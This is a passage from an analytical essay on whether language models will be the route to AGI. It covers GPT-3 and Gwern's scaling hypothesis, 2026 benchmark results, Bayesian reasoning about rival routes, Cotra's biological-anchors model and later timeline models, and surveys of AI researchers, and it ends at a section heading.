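The more surprising result was that GPT-3 could perform some tasks without further training. Until then, researchers usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 solved examples in the prompt, followed by an unsolved one for the model to complete, without changing its parameters. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 per cent right with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with many. The last score was a record for systems that answer without looking anything up. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

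GPT-3 was a single model that could switch between tasks, which counted against Drexler's picture of general ability spread over many narrow services. The forum writer Lanrian noticed this tension at the time, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. GPT-3 provided less evidence about brain emulation or hybrid systems, whose supporters had never claimed that language models would stop improving at GPT-3's size.

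Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction was likely to hit limits and would probably need to be combined with a different approach. They suggested learning goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images. Developers have since done all three, so although the systems of 2026 still belong to the language-model route, their success is not a clean test of what larger text predictors can do alone.

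### From better prediction to general intelligence

In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew a much larger conclusion from GPT-3. The argument starts with what a machine must know to predict text. A program that knows nothing needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, learning to spell words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to less than 3. Between 1 and 2 bits, the output starts to sound human for a few sentences. Humans get closer to 0.7 bits when they predict text.

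Gwern argued that the remaining gap contains the difficult parts of thinking, such as tracking who is alive in a story or knowing what happens to ice cream in a freezer. Mistakes of each kind add very little to the total error. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. A model that closed the whole gap would therefore have to reason, because learning word frequencies and grammar would have stopped reducing the error long before that point.

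Even Gwern had never found this persuasive by itself, because closing the gap might take more text than exists, or models might keep absorbing surface facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because performance was still improving with scale, and because the model could learn from a prompt although nobody had designed it to. The essay also describes game-playing agents, robot hands and image generators that became more stable or more general with more training. Gwern tentatively suggests that a network memorises when it has little data, but that when there are too many sums to memorise, learning arithmetic is the simplest way to predict them.

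According to what Gwern calls the strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a design that scales, they can train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Gwern attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which scale matters but researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one at a time.

The strong version of the scaling hypothesis does not require the network to be a language model. Gwern thought that even older recurrent networks would probably have worked, at greater expense, and took many examples of the benefits of scale from reinforcement learning. Someone could accept the whole hypothesis and still expect a giant agent trained in simulated worlds to reach AGI first. Gwern's essay therefore supports scenarios based only on language models less strongly than its influence might suggest.

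One of Gwern's figures also appears to be wrong. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss. But 3.3 is in bits, while the formula behind 1.73 gives natural-logarithm units. In those units GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was closer to a quarter. If anything, this strengthens Gwern's argument, because the same new abilities came with a smaller fall in loss. Gwern estimated that another thousandfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 30 per cent more, and admitted not knowing what abilities that would bring.

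The blogger nostalgebraist concentrated on that uncertainty in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The post breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the true randomness of text.
3. A perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities.
4. Models become smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

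Nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps but rejected the fourth, because he thought abstract reasoning might depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which no affordable amount of compute would achieve.

Nostalgebraist thought GPT-3's results did not settle the matter, because testing a model with prompts mixes the ability to do a task with the ability to guess which task the tester has in mind. A few French sentences with English translations cannot teach anyone French, but a model that already knows French can infer from them that the tester wants a translation. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller that researchers had trained specifically for each task. Nostalgebraist suspected that scale mostly made existing abilities more reliable, that larger models would be useful but "banal", and that little would come of their abstract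 reasoning.

Lanrian plotted GPT-3's benchmark scores against loss to try to measure how the two were related. Scores on most kinds of task rose steadily and at similar rates, although scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words rose abruptly after long staying flat. Lanrian extended the trends and thought that models would probably come close to the maximum on these benchmarks after five or six more orders of magnitude of compute. Such a model could still be much worse than people at many important tasks. This reading was more cautious than Gwern's, and it at least used task scores instead of loss alone.

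### How the early arguments fared

Gwern's broad forecast has held up well. In the 2020 essay, Gwern asked whether developers would soon be planning large models that handle several kinds of data and act as the core of agents trained on thousands of tasks. In a note added in 2025, Gwern answered "Roughly, yes." Gwern also suggested in a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance.

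The follow-up was wrong about some things. Gwern expected large companies to keep their models behind the scenes for fear of bad publicity, but ChatGPT appeared later that year. Gwern also expected continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release, to emerge naturally when developers trained models on a stream of new data. According to a later note, research still supports this, but developers do not yet use it in practice.

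Nostalgebraist's forecast about reasoning failed. By 2026, language-model systems were helping to solve open problems in mathematics, which is hard to describe as a more reliable version of what GPT-2 could do. There were earlier signs that the forecast might fail. Nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, four months after writing it, with added notes on preliminary results in which some abilities appeared suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

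The logical objection has held up better. A falling loss need not lead to affordable reasoning, and nobody has shown that it would have without the later training in reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its 2026 model, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Someone in 2021 could have been right to doubt that text prediction was enough but wrong to reject the language-model route.

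### Language models in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks but sees little advantage over a cheaper model for everyday ones.

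Results on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system works out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments, are more relevant to the choice of route. The ARC benchmarks are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, the one least favourable to language models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Astra learned quickly only after training on far more data than any person sees, but that criticism no longer supports a prediction that language models will fail at unfamiliar tasks.

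In software, writers at the newsletter Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra on practical tasks and concluded that it belonged to a new class of fully capable AI engineers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. On the software engineering version, Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra led the overall index with 166 and the mathematics version with 170. In AI research, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. An intern still works under supervision, so he was not describing a system that could run a research programme.

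Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the leading models, Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye explain that ordinary benchmarks can make models look more capable because test designers tend to choose easily graded tasks and measure progress against older AI instead of people, and because developers sometimes train models for the tests.

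The next round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any of the tasks. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

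These are weaknesses of judgement, which matter for the choice of route because research depends heavily on judgement. A system that prefers its first idea to a better one may be slow to find a new paradigm even if it writes excellent code. But the best average rose from 65 to 82 per cent between the October and November rounds, so it would be risky to base a scenario on these weaknesses lasting until 2030.

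### Improving, being enough and arriving first

People often treat three claims as one: that language models keep improving, that they are enough for AGI, and that no other route will get there before them. A set of scenarios that covers only language models depends on the third claim, which has the least direct evidence.

The case for continued improvement is very strong. The trend in loss held over a hundredfold extension with GPT-3, and results from 2026 show large gains on tasks that people care about. The scaling laws alone are weaker evidence for continued improvement than they were in 2020, because they describe pretraining and developers now do much of their training afterwards. Progress could slow if money, chips or data ran short. But a scenario in which language models stop improving at roughly their present level needs a specific reason.

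Whether language models are enough for AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it narrowly, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. By that standard he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, with important gaps in many tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived. Hong's results fit Mollick's description better than Brockman's. The evidence that language models are enough is now strong for work on a computer, but weaker for definitions of AGI that include physical skill or dealing with people, both of which Mollick leaves out.

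The claim that no other route will get there first compares language models with their rivals, but the scaling experiments tested only language models. The best argument for the claim is that if language models need only a few more years, another route has to catch up in that time, while most of language models' advantages keep growing. This argument is fairly strong against brain emulation, which is nowhere near ready. It is less conclusive against world models or large reinforcement-learning agents, which can run on the same chips and learn from many of the same videos and simulations. Kaplan and colleagues thought it natural to expect similar scaling laws for images, audio and video, so more compute may help rival routes too.

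The lack of a successful rival is also weak evidence that rivals don't work. DeepMind's Gato was a single network trained on text, games and robot control, and Gwern hoped in 2022 that a larger version would become a general-purpose agent. In a later note, Gwern says this research ended when the success of ChatGPT led Google to merge its AI laboratories and set DeepMind to work on a competing language model. A larger Gato might have failed, but Google's decision prevented anyone from finding out. Gwern also recalls in the note that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, appeared unexpectedly in 2020 and soon dominated their field. A surprise in image generation matters much less than a surprise route to AGI would, but this one happened while scaling was already succeeding elsewhere.

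The chance that language models reach AGI first can't be higher than the chance that they are enough to reach it. If, for illustration, there is a 90 per cent chance that they are enough, and a 90 per cent chance that they get there first if so, then the chance that they reach AGI first is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. Someone can therefore be quite confident about each part and still leave a 19 per cent chance of other outcomes, including that nobody builds AGI.

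### How far the evidence should move a planner

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should shift an opinion. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

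To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before GPT-3 a planner gives language models a 40 per cent chance of reaching AGI first and all other routes together 60 per cent, assuming that some route succeeds. The planner then judges the record since 2020 to be six times as likely if language models will reach AGI first as it would be if another route will. Multiplying the starting odds of 40 to 60 by six gives 4 to 1, or 80 per cent for language models and 20 per cent for the rest. In a set of scenarios that matched these chances, one in five would still use another route.

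To reach 95 per cent, the odds have to be 19 to 1. From the same starting point, this takes evidence 28.5 times likelier under the language-model route. The starting opinion makes a large difference:

| Starting chance for language models | Chance after evidence six times likelier | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 76 |
| 40% | 80% | 28.5 |
| 60% | 90% | 12.7 |

A ratio of six is compatible with such an impressive record because language models could improve for years and still lose, so a planner would expect much of the same progress even if another route were going to win. The ratio would be six, for example, if the record had a 90 per cent chance of occurring when language models win and a 15 per cent chance when they lose. Evidence that another route had hit a barrier would raise the ratio much more than another high benchmark score would, but nobody has produced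 such evidence for world models or hybrids.

A planner can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two independent results with a ratio of six each would have a combined ratio of 36 and raise the planner's probability from 40 to 96 per cent. Astra's scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 are not independent, because they come from one model and one training programme. A planner who has already counted the first should expect the second to some extent, so the second score's ratio is much closer to one.

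With 20 per cent left for other routes, a set of five scenarios like GO-Science's would have room for one in which another route wins. If the planner rounded each share to the nearest whole scenario, that scenario would disappear only once the other routes fell below 10 per cent. If language models start at 40 per cent, this requires a ratio above 13.5. Someone who believes that language models are almost at AGI could reasonably argue for a ratio that high in December 2026.

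That would have been much harder to defend in 2021, when Kokotajlo wrote a scenario built entirely on language models. The evidence then was mainly GPT-3 and a set of scaling laws whose estimate of how much training data models need would soon be revised. If that evidence was twice as likely under the language-model route as under the alternatives, it would have raised the planner's probability for that route only from 40 to 57 per cent.

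## How compute-based timeline models left other routes out

To compare routes to advanced AI, a planner needs some idea of how likely each is to succeed, and when. Since 2020, many of the best-known estimates have come from compute-anchored timeline models, which forecast when developers will be able to afford enough training compute. Scaling laws made this approach attractive because they suggested that more compute would bring predictable gains. But these models can include a route only if someone can estimate how much training compute it needs.

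The approach is older than language models. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with that of the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, a date he later moved to 2040. Early forecasts of this kind estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap, but they underestimated the cost of finding a program that would make it intelligent. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) set out to estimate that cost.

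Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know whether advanced AI had a serious chance of arriving within ten or twenty years. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) estimated in *Biological Anchors* that the foundation probably held most of the money in AI safety. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky called her forecast the one he found most informative. One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's post announcing the work, argued that everyone should derive their timelines from variations on her model.

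### Cotra's calculation

Cotra's target was transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she defined this more precisely as the world economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. The definition does not specify a method, but to get a number, Cotra used a proxy, the cost of training a single model that would have this effect once many copies were at work.

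The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that amount over time as algorithms improve.
3. Project the price of compute and the most that anyone would spend on one training run.
4. For each year, work out the chance that the affordable compute is at least as large as the requirement.

For the first step, which is the hardest, Cotra used the human brain as a guide. It has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, which fire about once a second and perform perhaps one to ten operations each time. This suggests that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. People's designs are often less efficient than nature's, so Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many. She then made six estimates, which she called biological anchors, of the compute needed to train such a model.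 The table gives her weight for each estimate, with median requirements from a 2022 explainer by Epoch AI.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
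| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The same size of network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | The same size of network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

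The weights add up to 90 per cent. Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that training with 2020 algorithms would take more compute than evolution used. In that case, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

The evolution anchor shows how she reached these figures. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor performed about 10⁴ operations a second, like a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations a second. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ seconds gives 10⁴¹ operations, more than 10¹⁷ times as many as GPT-3's training took.

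The three neural-network anchors differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A language model gets feedback after each word, a game-playing agent perhaps after a ten-minute match, and an animal only when it has or hasn't reproduced. In a simplified example, a model performs 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and needs 3 × 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback, about one for each parameter. If each piece takes 30 seconds of experience, training takes about 10³² operations. If each takes 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours), training requires a thousand times more. Cotra considered this delay her largest source of uncertainty.

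Epoch AI's explainer gives her approximate rates for the later steps. Better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years until it has fallen about a millionfold. From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output.

To see how these rates lead to a date, suppose that in 2025 a company can afford 10²⁷ operations and transformative AI requires 3 × 10³⁴. The company is short by a factor of 30 million, or about 25 doublings. Cheaper compute adds 0.4 doublings a year, higher spending 0.5 and better algorithms about 0.4. At 1.3 doublings a year, the company closes the gap in 19 years, in 2044, or somewhat later once spending reaches its limit. Cotra did this calculation with ranges of possible requirements. She estimated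 an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### Which routes fit the model

Cotra's model allows for systems other than language models. She counted an anchor as correct if any training run succeeded with about the predicted amount of compute, whatever the system's design. But the model does require a training run whose cost is determined by compute, so the seven routes described earlier fit it to different degrees. The matches below are approximate because Cotra classified amounts of compute, not designs.

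| Route | Place in Cotra's model |
|---|---|
| Language models | Closest to the short-horizon anchor, since feedback comes after each word |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | Any of the neural-network anchors, depending on how soon rewards come |
| World models | Any of the neural-network anchors, if their training costs follow similar trends |
| Brain-like learning | Closest to the lifetime and genome anchors |
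| Hybrid systems | Only the trained part |
| Many narrow services | None, since the model prices one general system |
| Brain emulation | None |

Cotra's model includes brain-like learning but gives it little weight. Cotra told Filan that the lifetime anchor would require a real break from how machine learning works, and that there was little time for one. She marked down the genome anchor for a similar reason, saying "we don't make models like that." Both reasons are fair for judging what 2020 algorithms could do, but weaker in a forecast that runs to 2100.

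Compute-based models left out hybrid systems for a different reason. Cotra mentions Deep Blue, the chess computer, as a classical program in which learning set only some of the values. Its programmers wrote most of the rest by hand, which used no training compute. She also told Filan that hand-written programs and many specialised models might together transform the economy before any single model could, which is close to Drexler's picture of AI services. She treated this possibility as a reason why transformative AI might arrive earlier than her model predicted, but did not add a figure for it.

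Brain emulation is the strangest omission, because every anchor is based on the brain. An emulation copies what a brain has already learned, so it does not need a training run. With a training requirement of zero, the model would date emulation to before 2020, which is absurd. Emulation would need a separate calculation based on scanning, knowledge of neurons and the cost of running the copy.

In Cotra's model, a new paradigm can enter only as algorithmic progress, which the model spreads smoothly over the years. At her rates, a method that needed a thousand times less compute would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress in one step. She also described a second kind of progress, a "breakthrough" that makes an impossible training run feasible. But she assumed that the 10 per cent of cases beyond the evolution anchor would not lead to transformative AI this century, so such a breakthrough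 would change almost nothing in her model.

According to Epoch AI's explainer, Cotra thought her model understated the chance of transformative AI at later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found paths that did not depend on scaling 2020 methods. She had no way to calculate how large this error was.

### What later models assume

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) sets the compute requirement as Cotra did and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It divides research on software and hardware into many tasks, then estimates how much additional effective compute it takes to go from automating 20 per cent of the tasks to all of them. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so ten times the compute with software three times as efficient counts as thirty times the effective compute. The AI Futures Project puts Davidson's original date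 for AGI at 2040, while Alexander puts it at 2043. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, works similarly and gives 2034 with its median settings.

In Davidson's model, automated researchers could invent a new paradigm, but it would show up only as greater efficiency. A reader could not tell from the results whether the gain came from a better-trained transformer or a machine that worked on different principles.

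Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, uses the scaling laws of language models, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much compute would make a model's writing hard to tell from a person's. *Timelines to Transformative AI* groups it with Cotra's report as a model that assumes the scaling hypothesis. Of all these timeline models, the Direct Approach is the most closely tied to language models, because it measures text, which an agent trained in a simulated world may not produce.

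In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, used benchmark results instead of the brain as the basis for its timeline model. The model extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, until AI can do all the coding at a leading company. It then estimates how quickly AI would acquire research taste, the ability to choose good directions and learn from experiments. Compute still matters, but in most of the project's simulations software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI.

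This avoids having to guess how much computation a brain performs, but it now starts from the record of language-model agents. A rival that cannot yet write software would not affect the trend, even if it were improving quickly at something else. Kokotajlo thinks present systems may be limited by weak continual learning and by the large amount of data they need. He expects paradigm shifts to overcome such limitations soon after AI has greatly accelerated research. As in *AI 2027*, the new paradigm comes after language models have provided most of that acceleration.

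The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In mid-2026, the project added two ways of setting the requirement: the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

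Forecasts based on task length, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about other routes, because all three extrapolate from the record of the same language-model systems. The update also concedes that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability is "increasingly fraught".

### The main objections to Cotra's model

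Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, attacked the whole method in 2021. According to Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Yudkowsky distrusted comparisons with biology and expected some paradigm shift that nobody could express as a steady gain in efficiency. Nobody could build a working aeroplane in 1900, for example, but many people could by 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better before then. He concluded that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra's median, through deep learning or its replacement.

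Alexander replies that no such shift had occurred by February 2026. Progress had come mainly from larger data centres and from software gains that researchers could measure as effective compute. He considers the arrival in 2024 of models that reason for longer before answering a noticeable bend in the trend, but not a new paradigm. This supports Cotra's picture of the 2020s. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's wider claim, which covered the three decades before 2050, because only about five of those years had passed. Alexander accepts that Yudkowsky's either-or argument was basically right about the date.

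David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he objected mainly to its "ecumenical" approach, which combines several quite different anchors into one forecast. The discussion of his review includes a Bayesian rule for combining two uncertain estimates of the same quantity. If one estimate centres on 10²⁸ operations and another, equally uncertain, on 10³⁶, the rule gives a narrower estimate centred on 10³². Cotra's weighted mixture would instead keep both peaks, with half the probability around each.

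The Bayesian combination makes sense if the anchors are separate measurements of one quantity. Cotra treats them as rival hypotheses about which kind of training will be enough, so a mixture is more appropriate, since averaging two rival theories can produce a number that neither supports. She also told Filan that the median was similar when she gave all six anchors equal weight or used only the three neural-network anchors, though equal weights noticeably changed the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. None of these checks added a route that the anchors had left out.

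Karnofsky gives the most useful defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but values the method for setting bounds on the date. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build transformative AI, and a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Epoch AI's explainer similarly calls the result a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because a shortage of data or suitable training environments could cause delay even when the compute is affordable.

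Leaving out other routes does little harm when a model only estimates the latest likely date. That date is enough for someone deciding whether to start preparing before 2050, but a regulator choosing what to monitor also needs to know what kind of AI will arrive.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra's median now looks about twenty years too late. She moved it to 2040 in 2022, and in early 2026 Alexander wrote that current opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Her account of why AI would improve has held up much better than her date, because spending on compute and the price of compute have both stayed fairly close to her projections.

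Alexander blames the error mainly on algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that software would become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but its efficiency roughly tripled each year, an increase of about 200 per cent. He says that she and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 figure may be too high for Cotra, since her approximate rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5.

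The simplified example above gives a rough check on his diagnosis. With Cotra's rates, the company closed its gap of 25 doublings in 2044. If software efficiency triples every year and her other rates stay the same, the date moves to 2035. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it moves to 2032. Faster algorithmic progress accounts for about nine of the twelve years' difference. John Crox, who reviewed Davidson's model in 2025, found that it gave 2030 when he used Epoch AI's figures.

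Cotra based her mistaken estimate of algorithmic progress on thin evidence, mostly one paper about image classifiers. In that paper, the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. This is a gain of about 68 per cent a year, twice the rate she chose. She chose a lower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that did not exist. Alexander thinks she should have raised the rate instead, since efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this part than on any other.

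Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, noticed a related weakness in Cotra's model, which used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. A range would have shown how much its forecast date depended on them. Alexander notes that Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the present median.

The largest error was therefore in the only part of the model that could have accounted for a new paradigm. A yearly tripling of efficiency might come from hundreds of small improvements or from one radical change, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Alexander's evidence suggests that these gains came from within the existing paradigm. If so, someone who had raised the rate in 2020 to allow for an unknown new method would have made a better forecast, even though no such method produced the gains.

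Shortening the forecast also made it less important that the models left out other routes, because those routes now had only a few years, rather than three decades, to overtake language models. In 2021 Cotra told Filan that if transformative AI might come soon, there was a good chance that her foundation already knew which institutions would build it and which architectures they would use. If planners could trust the shorter forecast, they therefore had a good reason to concentrate on language models.

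### From a missing estimate to a missing scenario

To calculate the chance of transformative AI by a given year, Cotra multiplied each anchor's weight by the chance that its compute requirement would be affordable by then, and added the results. A route with no compute estimate adds nothing to this total, so leaving it out gives the same final number as judging that it will fail.

Omitting a route may have little effect on a timeline forecast. Suppose an independent route that the model omits has a 10 per cent chance of producing transformative AI before 2050. Including it raises Cotra's 47 per cent to 1 − (0.53 × 0.9), or about 52 per cent. A forecaster could reasonably treat five points as minor, given how uncertain the other numbers are. The omission matters much more to a scenario writer, because a set of scenarios based on the model includes none in which that route succeeds.

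Forecasters often adjust their results to allow for what their models omit. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn altered the weights on Cotra's anchors to allow for wars, pandemics and unknown unknowns, all of which he expected to lengthen timelines. He told readers to look only at the final distribution, because the altered weights no longer had much meaning. One member of the AI Futures Project moved a median for automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, chiefly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and shortages of data. Such adjustments can improve a forecast date, but they cannot give a scenario writer another route to describe, because a delay of eighteen months could represent almost any development.

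It is less certain how often the models shaped the scenarios. The clearest case is *AI 2027*, whose writers built a timeline model to accompany it. But Kokotajlo says his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, came almost entirely from intuition, and it already covered only language models. The government scenarios varied the pace of progress but did not cite a compute-based model as the reason for leaving out other routes. The models probably strengthened an assumption that many writers already held.

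A quantitative model can include other routes, as Eth's MTAIR model did by giving each its own branch. Kokotajlo has raised the simpler possibility of giving new paradigms a fixed chance each year of changing the trend. If that chance were 2 per cent, for illustration, the cumulative chance would be about 17 per cent by the end of 2035 and 38 per cent by the end of 2050. Nobody has good evidence for the 2 per cent figure, but Cotra's weights also came from judgement, and she called choosing them the most subjective part of her work.

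## What researchers and investors backed meanwhile

Compute-based models left out several routes because nobody could estimate how much compute they would need. The omission mattered because many researchers had not given up on those routes. In 2025 most respondents to a well-known survey doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, and in 2026 investors put more than $3 billion into companies trying other approaches. That was still very little compared with spending on language models, and respondents who doubted scaling did not necessarily expect another route to win.

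### What surveys of researchers found

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half came from North America. In the section on AGI, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce it, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

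Many respondents also favoured elements of other routes. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. On embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world through a body, 75 per cent of those who answered thought embodiment was important for future research. "Half symbolic" is hard to define in practice. For example, language models now solve very difficult mathematics problems after training in which ordinary programs check their answers, and people could disagree about whether those programs count as a symbolic part of the system.

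Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presents the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents. It is probably a share of a smaller group, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent answered those in AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* chapter, and 31 per cent answered those on embodied AI. If the AGI questions had a similar response rate, roughly 150 to 260 people answered them.

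People with strong doubts may also have been more likely to choose the AGI questions. If they were twice as likely as others to do so, they would make up about 61 per cent of all respondents. Their share would fall below half only if they were more than three times as likely, so the majority is fairly robust within this sample.

The larger problem is who was in the sample. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield (*Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, 2025) that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to work for the companies using them. A mostly academic survey would miss many of them. Other surveys may have the opposite bias. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert samples can contain too many people who are optimistic about their field. They also report that rewording a question substantially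 changes researchers' answers.

The question's phrase "current approaches" is vague. Both news reports described the question as being about language models, although it covered all current AI. Respondents may have disagreed about whether long training with reinforcement learning was a current approach or a new one. If such training took a language model to AGI, the doubters could fairly say that scaling alone had not been enough, even though the language-model route had succeeded.

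Answers from early 2025 also predate a lot of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the following 18 months and found that AI progressed faster than AI experts had expected. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worse, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the AAAI result less weight in late 2026. But the forecasts Todd checked were about how fast AI would improve, and someone can underestimate that and still be right about a method's limits.

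No survey from 2026 appears to have repeated the AAAI question. The nearest substitute is the third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, written by a panel of twelve experts and published in November. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks scaling is running short of good new data and has become too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

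All three of those changes could happen within the language-model route. The panel is also not fully independent of the AAAI report. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge, was one of the AAAI report's 24 panel members, and Peter Norvig, another member, contributed to the report's chapter on AGI.

### What researchers published

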